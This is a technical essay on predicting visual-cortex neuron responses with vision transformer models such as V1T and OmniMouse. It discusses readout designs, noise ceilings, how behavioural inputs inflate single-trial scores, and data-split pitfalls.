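Neuroscientists usually use a vision transformer's features to predict the responses of neurons recorded in an animal, rather than predicting the transformer's units from features that people understand. Even a perfect model of a noisy neuron scores below 1, often far below, so a published score means little unless the reader knows what a perfect model would score.

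### The procedure

1. Choose a core, either frozen after training on photographs or trained on the neural recordings, like V1T's. Fine-tuning starts from the photograph-trained weights and lets the recordings adjust some of them.
2. Choose a layer and decide which tokens to pass on, such as the class token, the average of the patch tokens, or all the patch tokens in their grid.
3. Fit a readout that maps these features to each neuron's response.
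4. Hold out some images for testing, preferably ones that the animal saw several times.
5. Compare the predictions with the held-out responses, using a score that takes the neurons' noise into account.

A frozen core tests whether features learned for another purpose can predict the neurons' responses. Training the core on the available recordings instead tests whether the architecture can learn to predict those responses, and it requires much more neural data.

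### What each readout assumes about location

The least restrictive readout gives every feature at every token its own weight. V1T trains on only about 4,500 images per mouse, so this readout's results would depend heavily on the penalty for large weights. Other readouts need fewer weights because they make assumptions about where a neuron gets its input.

V1T's Gaussian readout is based on the assumption that features at one point on the token grid are enough to predict a neuron's response. *The Dynamic Sensorium competition for predicting large-scale mouse visual cortex activity* (Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues, 2023) used the same readout with convolutional cores and explains how it finds the point. For every training image, the readout draws a random position from the neuron's Gaussian and predicts from the features there. The Gaussian starts wide so that the training signal can reach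 positions far from the first guess. At test time, the readout always uses the centre.

Mueller, Papale and Groen (2025), in *Sample, Don’t Assume*, estimate a spatial map of any shape. They first fit a regression with every feature averaged evenly over the image. They then use only a random subset of positions, score the regression's predictions on the training images, and assign that score to each position in the subset. After many rounds, each position's average score becomes its spatial weight in a final regression. Their features came from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, but the method would work equally well on a grid of patch tokens.

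They tested it on recordings from two macaques that saw about 22,000 images. The sampled maps predicted responses better than Gaussian maps in V1 and in two later areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In V4 and IT, Gaussian maps did worse than equal weights. A very wide Gaussian is practically the same as equal weights, so perhaps the search didn't include wide enough Gaussians.

Mueller and colleagues also conclude that Gaussian models overestimate the size of receptive fields, but they measured the two sizes differently. For the Gaussian model, they chose the width that gave the best predictions. For the sampled map, they chose the Gaussian that correlated best with it, and correlation ignores a uniform background. A neuron with a small centre and a faint, widespread field would therefore get a larger size from the Gaussian model, even if both methods described it correctly.

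A sampled map still applies to every feature equally. *Spatiofeatural receptive field modeling of primate IT cortex neurons* (Jagadeesh, Najafian and colleagues, 2025) reports IT neurons whose spatial preference depends on the feature, for example neurons that prefer eyes in the upper visual field and mouths in the lower. A full linear readout can describe such a neuron because it has separate weights for eyes and mouths at each position.

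Adeli and colleagues let the part of the image used to predict each brain area vary from image to image. Their readout compares a learned query for each area with keys computed from DINOv2's patch tokens, then uses the resulting weights to average the tokens. With half of the training images, this readout matched ridge regression fitted on all of them. In the first participant, it predicted 60% of the explainable variance with one query per area and 63% with one query per point on the cortex. Almost all of the gain came from early visual areas. This makes sense because points in these areas have small receptive fields in different places, so one set of weights per area is too coarse.

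Ridge regression may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. A full linear readout from 961 patch tokens of 768 numbers each to about 30,000 points on the cortex needs about 22 billion weights. Adeli and colleagues list the ridge model's size as about 900 million, so they may have given it a coarser grid of tokens.

| Readout | Assumption about location | A neuron it describes poorly |
|---|---|---|
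| Full linear | None, but each position's weights are fixed | One that responds to the colour of a face, wherever the face appears |
| Gaussian | One point on the grid supplies all the features | One driven by two separate regions, unless the core brings their information together |
| Randomly sampled | One fixed map of any shape, shared by all features | One that prefers different features in different parts of its field |
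| Attention-based | The region can change with the image | One whose field differs from those of other neurons that share its query |

### The retinotopic map in V1T's readout

A V1 cell's position in the cortex corresponds to the part of the scene it responds to, a property called retinotopy. Li and colleagues coloured each cell of one mouse by its readout position and found that the colours changed smoothly across the cortex. They present this as a sign that the transformer core recovers the same map as earlier convolutional models.

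The readout partly supplies that smoothness. It uses a small network to compute each cell's position from the cell's two coordinates in the cortex, rather than learning each position separately. With 30 hidden units, as in V1T, this network has only 152 parameters for all 8,372 cells in that mouse. A network this small will almost always send neighbouring cells to neighbouring positions, whatever core supplies the features. The map's lack of abrupt jumps is therefore not a finding, but its direction and scale are, because the responses determine them.

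One could test the map by learning every position without the coordinates and checking whether neighbouring cells still end up close together. Shuffling the coordinates among the cells and refitting would show how much the predictions depend on them. A better test would compare the positions with receptive fields measured in the animal. Turishcheva and colleagues' recordings would allow this for their own models, because some of the mice also saw light and dark dots at 105 places on the monitor.

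### Two correlations and a noise ceiling

Suppose the animal sees each test image several times. Let $r_{ij}$ be a neuron's response to repeat $j$ of image $i$, and $o_{ij}$ the model's prediction. The single-trial correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two over all the individual trials:

$$\rho_{\text{single}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_{ij},\, o_{ij})}{s_r\, s_o}$$

Here $s_r$ and $s_o$ are the standard deviations of the responses and the predictions. Both are computed over all test trials, as is the covariance. The correlation to average applies the same formula to responses and predictions averaged over the repeats of each image. Turishcheva and colleagues compute each score for each neuron and then average over neurons.

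Averaging over repeats removes much of the noise, so the same model usually gets a higher correlation to average. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could get if it knew only the image. Let $F$ be the fraction of single-trial variance that the image determines, and assume that the rest varies independently from trial to trial. A perfect model predicts the image-driven part exactly, so its correlation with an average of $J$ trials is

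$$\rho_{\max}(J) = \sqrt{\frac{F}{F + (1-F)/J}}$$

If $F$ is 20%, the ceiling for a single trial is $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. Averaging ten trials reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.08, which raises the ceiling to $\sqrt{0.2/0.28} \approx 0.85$. A model that scores 0.40 would therefore explain 80% of the image-driven variance if the score came from single trials, but only 22% if it came from ten-trial averages.

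Experimenters estimate the ceiling from the repeats, often by correlating the average of half the trials with the average of the other half. In this example, correlating five trials with the other five gives 0.56. The Spearman-Brown formula, $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, converts this to 0.71, the reliability of all ten trials together. Reliability is a correlation between two noisy averages, but a perfect model's prediction has no noise, so the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, 0.85.

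The two scores together also give a rough estimate of $F$. If a model's prediction depends only on the image, dividing its correlation to average by its single-trial correlation gives $\sqrt{J/(1+(J-1)F)}$, however good the model is. Li and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a plain vision transformer on images alone. The convolutional network scored 0.300 on single trials and 0.551 on ten-trial averages, which gives an $F$ of 22%. The transformer scored 0.319 and 0.568, which gives 24%. The 20% in the example is therefore realistic for mouse V1. The single-trial ceiling for these recordings is then about 0.48, and the transformer reaches about two thirds of it. The estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over thousands of neurons with different amounts of noise.

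This ceiling doesn't apply to V1T itself, which also receives running speed and pupil measurements and can use them to predict some of the variation between repeats. Turishcheva and colleagues point out that when behaviour is an input, no two trials are true repeats, because the animal behaves differently in each. They add that nobody has yet found a way to calculate the best possible score without further assumptions, so they rank models by the uncorrected single-trial correlation.

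### V1T's results in 2023

V1T's single-trial correlation averaged 0.426 across its five main mice, compared with 0.378 for the best earlier convolutional network, and was higher in every mouse. Both networks received the same behavioural measurements. When they received only images, the gap was smaller, with 0.319 for the plain transformer and 0.300 for the convolutional network, so part of V1T's advantage comes from how it uses the behavioural measurements.

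In the second dataset, with colour images and ten mice, V1T scored 0.368 and the convolutional network 0.309, a lead of 19%. The lead shrinks to about 13% without one mouse, on which the convolutional network scored only 0.184 and V1T scored 0.387. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained convolutional networks raised the score for that mouse to 0.341, so the low score was probably due to a failed training run. With five networks of each kind, the convolutional network scored slightly higher than V1T on correlation to average in this dataset, 0.567 to 0.562, although V1T still led on single trials.

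V1T's advantage also depends on the amount of training data. In the main dataset, it overtook the convolutional network at 1,500 training images per mouse and was still improving at 4,500, whereas the convolutional network levelled off at around 3,500. Li and colleagues expect convolutional networks to do better when only about 500 images are available.

They also tested whether the core learns features that generalise to other animals. They trained it on four mice, froze it, and fitted a new readout to the fifth. In a harder test, they trained it on the second dataset, with the colours averaged to grey, and fitted readouts to the mice in the first dataset.

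| How the model learned | V1T | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Core and readouts trained on all five mice | 0.426 | 0.378 |
| Core and readout trained on the tested mouse alone | 0.388 | 0.376 |
| Core from the other four mice, new readout | 0.410 | 0.384 |
| Core from the second dataset, new readouts | 0.345 | 0.329 |

Training on other mice as well raised V1T's score by 5.6% over training on the tested mouse alone, compared with 2.2% for the convolutional network. This is good evidence that the transformer core learns something that mice have in common. Fitting the readout for a new mouse still requires thousands of responses from that mouse, and neither model can predict a neuron without recordings from it.

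V1T kept its lead across datasets, but its performance fell more, by 19.0% compared with 12.9%. The transformer may have adapted too closely to the conditions of one experiment or had too little data. The second dataset contains about 10,000 neurons in total, a quarter as many as the first. Training a core on a quarter of the neurons in the first dataset would help distinguish these explanations.

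### Movies and larger datasets

The 2023 Sensorium competition replaced photographs with movies. Models had to predict responses 30 times a second, whereas V1T predicts a single number summarising almost half a second of activity, so their scores aren't comparable. One track tested models on new natural movies, and the other used five kinds of stimulus, including moving stripes, flashing dots and still photographs.

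In 2025, *Movie-trained transformer reveals novel response properties to dynamic stimuli* introduced ViV1T, a transformer trained only on natural movies. It predicted responses to both natural and artificial stimuli better than earlier models, with fewer parameters and a shorter running time. The result for artificial stimuli is more interesting because the model had to generalise to kinds of stimulus it had never seen.

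*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva et al., 2026) uses 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, with more than two million neurons. Its model passes the video through a vision transformer trained from scratch, then uses further attention layers to combine the output with the animal's behaviour and, optionally, the activity of other neurons.

| Model | Natural movies | Other kinds of stimulus |
|---|---|---|
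| Strongest baseline from the organisers | 0.197 | 0.129 |
| Competition winner | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| OmniMouse, 80 million parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The second track, which the organisers call "out-of-domain", was not out-of-domain for OmniMouse, because its full training data include all five kinds of stimulus. Willeke and colleagues also trained a version on the competition's ten mice, but the published data for five of those mice include responses to the same five kinds. OmniMouse's 0.30 is therefore evidence that it can predict new neurons' responses to familiar kinds of stimulus, which is easier than ViV1T's task.

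Progress on photographs has been slower. On the 2022 competition track that supplied behavioural measurements, OmniMouse matched the winner's score of 0.45. V1T's best version had already reached 0.444 on one of that competition's two hidden test sets. On the track without these measurements, OmniMouse scored 0.37 and the winner 0.33.

Willeke and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 300 million parameters. Predictions of neural activity improved little beyond about 80 million parameters but kept improving with more recording sessions. They conclude that the amount of data limits the predictions, which fits V1T's steady improvement with more images. They suspect that the mice may also have seen too little variety, so more hours of similar movies might help less than new kinds of stimuli.

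OmniMouse also shows why a single-trial correlation should be reported with the model's inputs. The 80-million-parameter model scored 0.29 when given only the activity of 256 other neurons recorded at the same time, and 0.37 when also given the movie. Neurons share much of the variability that counts as noise for a model given only the image, so a model given the activity of some neurons can predict part of that variability in others.

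### Frozen features and the handling of tokens

Frozen transformers have done less well in mouse V1. *Encoding Mouse V1 with Vision Transformers* (2026), a project page that has not been peer reviewed, compares a small DINOv2 model with a convolutional network trained on the recordings. Each model is scored by the fraction of explainable variance it captures, which corrects for noise, so a perfect model scores 1.

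| Core | Fraction of explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, frozen | 0.32 |
| Same, last two blocks fine-tuned | about 0.52 |
| Same, last four blocks fine-tuned | 0.54 |
| Convolutional network trained on the neurons | 0.67 |

These numbers look much higher than V1T's, but they are on a different scale. If the image determined 20% of single-trial variance, a fraction of 0.67 would correspond to a single-trial correlation of $\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.2} \approx 0.37$, and a fraction of 0.32 to a correlation of 0.25.

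The page attributes this to the transformer's coarse grid. A 64 × 128-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives only 4 × 8 tokens, far too few to separate the small receptive fields of V1 cells. V1T's tests support this explanation. The model scored 0.426 with 1,653 overlapping patches, but at most 0.392 with the most compact patching method Li and colleagues tried.

Besides the coarse grid, another possible reason is that resizing the images from 66 × 264 pixels halved their width relative to their height, which changes the orientation of every slanted edge. Enlarging each image to 224 × 896 pixels before it enters the frozen network would give 14 × 56 tokens and keep the proportions. If the score barely changed, the features would be the reason.

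Token handling also affects comparisons with human brain data. In Adeli and colleagues' fMRI study, a linear readout from DINOv2's class token explained 38% of the explainable variance in the first participant, compared with 56% for ridge regression on the patch tokens. Weighting the patches by how likely they are to attract a viewer's gaze also gave 38%. Testing only the class token would have underestimated how well DINOv2 predicts responses in the visual cortex.

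Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, found a similar effect with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp. They compared six convolutional networks with DINOv2 and a CLIP transformer, using recordings from ten people who had seen 16,540 training images four times each and 200 test images 80 times each. For every layer, they compressed the features, fitted a linear regression to 17 channels at the back of the head, and correlated the predictions with the averaged test responses.

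Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the recorded neurons about equally well from early layers. In deeper layers, the convolutional networks' predictions got worse, while the transformers' stayed accurate as long as the patch tokens were kept separate. When Baghel and colleagues pooled DINOv2's tokens into one vector, the model's best correlation was 0.646, below the 0.670 of the convolutional ResNet-50.

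They conclude that architecture matters more than the training objective, partly because ResNet-50 scored almost the same when trained without labels (0.673). But the difference between a convolutional and a transformer version of CLIP disappeared when they kept the patch tokens separate. This suggests that at least some of the apparent effect of architecture comes from discarding the image's layout. They report that earlier fMRI work by Conwell and colleagues found that the two architectures predict the human visual system about equally well under matched training, and that the objective and the training images matter more.

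The high EEG correlations come largely from averaging 80 trials. If the image determined only 2% of the variance on a single trial, the highest possible correlation with the 80-trial average would still be 0.79. An EEG correlation of 0.67 therefore doesn't mean that these networks describe the human brain better than V1T describes mouse V1.

### What a random split hides

All these scores depend on which images the experimenter held out. A random split makes the test images resemble the training images as closely as possible, which can hide several problems.

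Near-duplicate images in the training and test sets inflate scores here, as they do for transformer units, and so can neighbouring movie frames. Turishcheva and colleagues recorded neurons about eight times a second and interpolated the responses to 30 values a second, so almost four consecutive values come from each interval between measurements. Splitting by frame would put values computed from the same measurements into both sets. The competition therefore holds out whole movies, and OmniMouse leaves a gap of five frames between the past activity it receives as input and the activity it predicts.

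The problem also occurs with still photographs, because a neuron's responses can drift during a session. In the 2022 competition, the test images appeared at random moments among the training images, so a model could learn the drift from training trials and use it to predict responses on the test trials just before or after them. The rules allowed this, but the accuracy gained this way isn't evidence about vision. Li and colleagues report that V1T would have come second overall, and first among models that ignored trends in the responses over time. Adeli and colleagues avoided the issue by testing on each participant's last three sessions.

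A random split also can't show how well a model predicts responses to a different kind of image. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, using electrode recordings, mostly from IT, in seven macaques that saw 8,233 photographs over 109 sessions. They took features from eight frozen networks, including a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, and fitted a ridge regression to each neuron. In one test they held out a random quarter of the images, and in others the quarter with the highest contrast, saturation, brightness, hue or colour temperature.

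Performance dropped for every network. The best case was CLIP on images with a high colour temperature, which kept 66% of the score from the random split. The worst was the supervised vision transformer on highly saturated images, which kept 20%. The scores are squared correlations, so the correlations fell less, to about 81% and 45% of their original values.

Part of the drop may be unrelated to generalisation. Suppose contrast is spread evenly over its range and determines half of a neuron's variance, and that a model captures the effect of contrast perfectly but nothing else. On a random test set, its squared correlation is 0.5. In the top quarter of the range, contrast has only a sixteenth of the variance, so the squared correlation drops to 0.06, about 12% of the original. The model's errors are no larger, but the high-contrast test set contains less of the variation that it can explain.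 IT neurons probably depend much less on contrast than this, but the ratios still compare test sets of different difficulty.

Madan and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the drop. They measured the distance from each test image to its nearest training image in a ResNet's feature space, then averaged these distances over the test set. Larger average distances went with lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.45 across all the splits by image property. This correlation is moderate, so the distance can indicate that a test set is unusual but can't replace testing the model on it.

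To isolate generalisation, an experimenter can keep the test images fixed and change only the training set. One model trains on low-contrast images alone, and another trains on the same number of images from the full contrast range, excluding the test images. Both predict neural responses to the same high-contrast photographs, so the noise ceiling and spread of contrast are the same, and any difference between their scores comes from the training images.

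## When running, arousal and gaze are inputs to the model

V1T predicts the responses of a mouse's neurons from the image the mouse sees, along with its running speed, pupil size, the rate at which pupil size is changing, and the pupil's horizontal and vertical position. The behavioural inputs raise the model's score a lot, but most of the improvement comes from predicting how a neuron's response to the same image varies between trials, and some of it may not reflect the brain's state.

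### Why researchers add behaviour

A neuron in mouse V1 responds differently to the same stimulus depending on what the animal is doing. *Flexible neural population dynamics govern the speed and stability of sensory encoding* (Horrocks, Rodrigues and Saleem, 2024) reports recordings from 1,583 V1 neurons in five mice that watched moving dots while standing still or running on a wheel. Running roughly doubled the average range of a neuron's responses across dot speeds, from 2.17 to 4.41 spikes per second. During running, 38% of neurons were reliably tuned to dot speed, compared with 26% at rest. Neurons tuned in both states became tuned sooner after the dots appeared when the mice were running, at a median of 100 milliseconds instead of 180.

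A model that receives only the image makes the same prediction every time the image is shown, so it will be wrong on the running trials, the resting trials or both. If it also receives running speed, it can adjust its prediction to each trial.

### How behaviour enters the model

The simplest method is to treat each measurement as an extra image channel. If the standardised running speed is 0.7, the experimenter adds a channel to the photograph and sets every pixel in that channel to 0.7. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) does this with running speed, pupil size and the change in pupil size.

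An eye movement changes which part of the monitor falls on a neuron's receptive field, so models usually feed pupil position to a separate small network called a shifter. The shifter converts the two pupil coordinates into a horizontal and a vertical shift, then moves every neuron's readout position by that amount. The correction can be large. A 25-inch monitor is about 55 cm wide, so each of V1T's 64 columns of input pixels covers 0.86 cm. At a distance of 15 cm, turning the eye 10° from the centre moves the line of sight by 2.6 cm, or about 3 pixels, which is also the standard deviation of a typical receptive field fitted to the transformer's outputs.

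V1T adds a further route. At the start of each block $b$, a small network called the B-MLP turns the vector of behavioural measurements $\mathbf{x}_{\text{beh}}$ into a vector as long as a token, and the model adds it to every token:

$$\mathbf{z}_j \leftarrow \mathbf{z}_j + \mathbf{v}_b, \qquad \mathbf{v}_b = \text{B-MLP}_b(\mathbf{x}_{\text{beh}})$$

The residual stream can carry this vector to the readout, where it adds $c$ to a neuron's weighted sum $a$. V1T's output is $\mathrm{ELU}(a) + 1$, which equals $e^a$ when $a$ is negative and $a + 1$ otherwise. Adding $c$ therefore multiplies weak responses by $e^c$ and increases strong responses by $c$. This lets a module that only adds vectors imitate a change in a neuron's gain, which scales all its responses.

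Li and colleagues found that using one B-MLP for all blocks, or putting it only in the first block, lowered performance by 2–4%. Giving each mouse its own B-MLP didn't help, so behaviour seems to affect the features in much the same way in all five animals. The module has a small advantage over adding behaviour as extra image channels. A plain vision transformer with those channels had a single-trial correlation of 0.414, compared with 0.426 for V1T.

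*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) separates gaze from the animal's state more strictly. Its model predicts responses to movies in several visual areas of the mouse. A perspective module uses eye tracking and monitor geometry to work out what the mouse sees, and a modulation module processes running and pupil size. Removing the perspective module lowered accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the modulation module lowered it by 2.8%. These losses are much smaller than the effect of behaviour on V1T's score, but Wang and colleagues used a noise-normalised correlation. That measure is normally computed from averages over repeats, so predicting single trials well does little to raise it.

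OmniMouse turns each of the five behavioural measurements into its own token. Willeke and colleagues either supply all five tokens or hide all five and train the model to reconstruct them. The same trained model can therefore make predictions with or without behavioural data.

### What the gain consists of

Li and colleagues trained two of their models both with and without behaviour. Each cell below shows the score with images alone, then the score with behaviour.

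| Model | Single-trial correlation | Correlation to average (ten repeats) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.300 → 0.378 | 0.551 → 0.578 |
| Plain vision transformer | 0.319 → 0.414 | 0.568 → 0.621 |

Adding the behavioural inputs raises the transformer's single-trial correlation by 30% but its correlation to average by only 9%. Averaging removes most of the variation between repeats, so this difference suggests that the behavioural inputs mainly help the model predict that variation.

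The four scores also give a rough estimate of how much. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained. Let $x$ be the extra share that is the same in every repeat of an image, and $y$ the extra share that varies independently between repeats. Averaging ten trials keeps $x$ and divides $y$ by ten:

$$x + y = 0.414^2 - 0.319^2 = 0.070$$

$$x + \frac{y}{10} = V\,(0.621^2 - 0.568^2) = 0.020$$

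Here $V$ is the variance of a ten-trial average as a fraction of single-trial variance. The image-only transformer's scores imply that the image determines about 24% of single-trial variance, so $V = 0.24 + 0.76/10 \approx 0.316$. Solving the two equations gives $y \approx 0.055$ and $x \approx 0.014$. Nearly four fifths of the gain therefore comes from variation between repeats of the same image. For the convolutional network, the share is about nine tenths. Both shares are rough because they depend on the 24% estimate.

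A neuron's responses to repeats of the same photograph vary partly because the mouse's gaze shifts. If the mouse looks left on one repeat and right on the next, different parts of the photograph fall on the neuron's receptive field, so a model that corrects for gaze is a better model of vision. The published scores don't separate this improvement from the gains due to running and arousal.

The part of the improvement that remains after averaging is also ambiguous. The model may have learned the neurons' image preferences better because behaviour accounted for some of the noise in the training data. Alternatively, the behavioural measurements may differ systematically between images and so give the model a second source of information about the image.

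Comparing V1T with the image-only noise ceiling, about 0.49 here, is also misleading. The calculation above, repeated with V1T's scores, attributes only about 12% of single-trial variance to the part that is the same in every repeat. That is half of what the image determines, even though V1T's score of 0.426 is 87% of the ceiling. A model with behavioural inputs can exceed the image-only ceiling. If the image determined 24% of the variance and behaviour another 10%, a perfect model that received both would reach $\sqrt{0.34} \approx 0.58$.

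Li and colleagues divided the test trials into thirds by pupil size and found that V1T's predictions were 17.5% better for the third with the largest pupils than for the third with the smallest. They expected a difference because large pupils indicate arousal, which changes the strength of visual responses. But stronger responses are easier for any model to predict. When the image determines 24% of the variance on small-pupil trials, a 25% increase in gain with unchanged noise would raise the ceiling on prediction performance by about 17%. The image-only transformer might therefore show the same difference.

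### Pupil size measures more than arousal

Researchers include pupil size because it increases with arousal, but it also depends on light. *Adult-Onset Auditory Deprivation Enhances Attenuation of Neural Responses in the Visual Cortex* notes that rodent pupils respond both to brightness and to neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that accompanies changes in arousal. If a bright photograph makes the pupil shrink, pupil size gives the model information about the photograph. The effect may be small, since the same paper found no noticeable dilation in response to its stimuli. It would also be less distinct in V1T's data, because the pupil takes time to react and each photograph is shown for only half a second, so pupil size may partly reflect the previous photograph.

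Pupil size also affects how much light reaches the retina. A pupil with 1.5 times the diameter lets in 2.25 times as much light. *The central histaminergic system slows visual processing in the retina* points out that this extra light strengthens visual responses. It could also alter tuning. Rhim, Coello-Reyes and Nauhaus (2021), in *Variations in photoreceptor throughput to mouse visual cortex and the unique effects*, found that in anaesthetised mice in dim to moderate light, the level of light adaptation sets the balance between rod and cone input to V1. A model could thus learn that a neuron's preferences change with pupil size even if arousal had no direct effect on the cortex.

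Pupil size is hard to separate from running too. Larsen and Waters (2018) report in *Neuromodulatory Correlates of Pupil Dilation* that a mouse's pupil widens when the animal moves its whiskers or runs. The voltage of the mouse's cortical cells typically rises three to four seconds before it starts walking, and its pupil dilates about a second after the voltage rises. Pupil size and running speed are therefore two delayed measurements of one underlying change, so the weights a model gives them are not a reliable guide to their separate effects.

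### Movement, or the image that movement changes?

An animal's eyes often move when its body does, so body movement can predict activity in the visual cortex simply because the image on the retina changes. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, tested this explanation in two macaques. The monkeys could move their limbs and faces but not their heads. They looked at a small dot while a stimulus was on the screen, so the experimenters knew what was on the retina. At other times their eyes moved freely.

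Talluri and colleagues fitted a linear model to each of 900 neurons in V1 and neighbouring areas. Its inputs included the task, the stimulus and movements extracted from video. They measured how much less of the variance the model explained without the movement inputs, and counted a neuron as related to movement if the drop exceeded 0.1% of the variance.

| Period | Neurons related to movement |
|---|---|
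| Eyes moving freely | 67% |
| Eyes on the dot | 5% |

Only face movements contributed significantly more when the monkeys' eyes were free than during fixation. Adding eye position, eye velocity and pupil size to the model substantially reduced the contribution of face movements. These results strongly support the retinal explanation for macaques. A lack of movement during fixation is unlikely to explain the difference, because movement explained even less variance on the fixation trials in which the monkeys moved more.

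In mice, however, running still changed the time course of V1 responses after Horrocks and colleagues removed trials with eye movements. When the mice were stationary with large pupils, the effects were weak compared with those of running, so extra light through the pupil is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, because pupils probably open wider during running than they ever do at rest.

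Talluri and colleagues note that an earlier study found strong effects of movement in mice that couldn't run, so seated macaques' inability to run may not explain the difference between the species. In a model of mouse V1, running speed therefore probably measures a real change in the cortex. In a model of macaque V1 without good eye tracking, movement inputs would mostly make up for missing information about gaze. Head-fixed macaques may also be a poor guide to primates in ordinary life. *Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets* argues that coordinated movements of the eyes, head and body create patterns of retinal input quite unlike those in head-fixed experiments.

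*Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models* predicts brain activity in 13 people who watched a film with their eyes free to move. Its gaze-aware model uses a network's features only from the place where the person was looking. This model significantly predicted 53% of the voxels, compared with 57% for a model that used features from the whole frame and had 112 times as many parameters. A control model that always used features from the centre of the frame predicted only 32%. The control has as many parameters as the gaze-aware model, so its lower score shows that the gaze measurements carry useful information.

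### Slow drift

Running, pupil size and neural responses can all change slowly over a recording session. A mouse may run less as it tires, while the strength of the recorded signal changes for unrelated reasons. Two slow series often correlate by accident, because neighbouring trials aren't independent pieces of evidence. If the correlation between successive values is $\rho_1$ in one series and $\rho_2$ in the other, the correlation between two unrelated series of $N$ trials has a standard deviation of about

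$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1 + \rho_1\rho_2}{1 - \rho_1\rho_2}}$$

For 6,000 independent trials, this standard deviation is 0.013. It rises to 0.13 if both series have a correlation of 0.99 between successive trials, which means the correlation halves about every 70 trials (roughly a minute in V1T's data). Slower changes raise it further.

V1T's test trials are scattered among its training trials, so they don't reveal when the model relies on a coincidental link between behavior and responses within a session. If a neuron's signal faded over a session while the mouse also ran less, the model could learn that slow running predicts weak responses. That rule would work on both the training and test trials but fail in another session.

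V1T doesn't receive the time of a trial, but running speed and pupil size can partly replace it. Talluri and colleagues dealt with this problem by including a separate input for slow drift in their model, so that they attributed to movement only what drift couldn't explain.

Drift over longer periods can also depend on the stimulus. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, imaged the same V1 neurons in 12 mice about once a week for five to seven weeks. Responses to gratings were very stable, and 96% of the neurons tuned to orientation in the first session kept their preference to within one step of the 12 directions shown. Responses to a natural film changed progressively in most of the mice, even in neurons that responded to both stimuli, and eye movements didn't explain the change. A single slow change in gain can't describe these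 neurons, because it would affect their responses to both stimuli equally. An experimenter who checks an old model against the animal's grating responses could therefore miss that its predictions for natural images are outdated.

### Does V1T's attention follow the mouse's gaze?

Li and colleagues computed the centre of mass of V1T's attention rollout map for each test trial and correlated it with pupil position. The correlation averaged 0.525 horizontally (0.46 to 0.68 across the five mice) and 0.409 vertically (0.30 to 0.57). They conclude that the attention maps can reveal how behaviour affects neural responses.

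The difficulty is that V1T receives pupil position as an input in every block, so the correlation compares an input with something the model computes from it. The attention formula shows how the input can move the map. Leaving out layer normalisation, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ after the B-MLP has added $\mathbf{v}$ to both is

$$(W_Q\mathbf{z}_i + W_Q\mathbf{v})\cdot(W_K\mathbf{z}_j + W_K\mathbf{v})$$

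where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the maps that produce queries and keys. When this is multiplied out, every term that contains $W_K\mathbf{v}$ is the same for all $j$ and cancels in the softmax. Behaviour therefore changes the attention weights only through $(W_Q\mathbf{v})\cdot(W_K\mathbf{z}_j)$. This term doesn't depend on $i$, so it raises or lowers the score of token $j$ for all tokens at once. Since $\mathbf{z}_j$ includes a position embedding, the model can learn to favour tokens on the left whenever the pupil is in a certain position. This would shift the centre of mass of the whole map.

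The correlation is therefore good evidence that V1T uses pupil position when it distributes attention, but it does not measure the neurons' receptive fields. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the attention weights "correlate with the population receptive fields", meaning the area of the image that drives the recorded neurons as a group. The analysis compares the attention maps with pupil positions, and its only link to the receptive fields is that the experimenters had centred the monitor on them.

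Even as a test of gaze correction, the result doesn't show the direction or size of the shift. Li and colleagues report absolute correlations, so a map that moved the wrong way would score just as well. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. On this monitor, a 10° eye movement should shift the region that drives a neuron by about 3 pixels, but a map that moved by a tenth of a pixel could have the same correlation. The shifter may also already do most of the correction in the readout, which makes the result harder to interpret.

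A more informative experiment would change only the pupil-position input and use gradients to map each output's receptive field at each position. The field should move in the direction of gaze by the distance the geometry predicts. Researchers could then compare that shift with receptive fields measured in the animal at different eye positions. They could also retrain the model without pupil position. If attention still correlated with gaze, the correlation would have to come from the photographs or the remaining behavioural inputs.

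### Five checks

A behaviour-only baseline receives the behavioural measurements but no image, and its score can be reported beside the full model's. Li and colleagues don't report one. If behaviour simply adds to the response, the estimate of 0.055 implies a single-trial correlation of about $\sqrt{0.055} \approx 0.23$. A much higher score would suggest that behaviour duplicates information in the image, while a much lower one would suggest that behaviour mostly scales or shifts the response to the image, which a model without the image can't predict. A second baseline that receives only the time of each trial would show how much slow drift could contribute.

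Randomly shuffling the behavioural measurements among the ten repeats of a test image, while leaving the recorded responses in place, breaks the link between behaviour and the individual trial. It preserves any information that behaviour carries about the image. The drop in single-trial correlation shows how much the model relies on the trial-specific link.

The shuffled score underestimates what the model would achieve from the image alone, because incorrect behaviour adds errors to the predictions. Based on the earlier estimates, the plain transformer's score should fall from 0.414 to about 0.28, which is lower than the 0.319 of the model trained without behaviour. Averaging the predictions over all ten sets of measurements avoids the added errors and should give about 0.34. To test whether behaviour carries information about the image, the experimenter can swap all ten sets between images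 and check whether the correlation to average falls.

A block split holds out a continuous stretch of the session instead of scattered trials, and leaves a gap on either side. The gaze-aware fMRI study holds out the middle fifth of each run and drops eight seconds of data at each boundary. Scores will probably fall for every model because the neurons drift, so the useful comparison is how much adding behaviour improves the score under each split. If the gain is large with a random split and small with a block split, the model was probably using behaviour as a proxy for time.

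One test is to retrain the model without running speed, then without pupil size, and so on. Li and colleagues leave such tests to future work. Hiding one measurement from the already trained OmniMouse can't replace retraining, because OmniMouse was trained only with all five measurements present or all five hidden.

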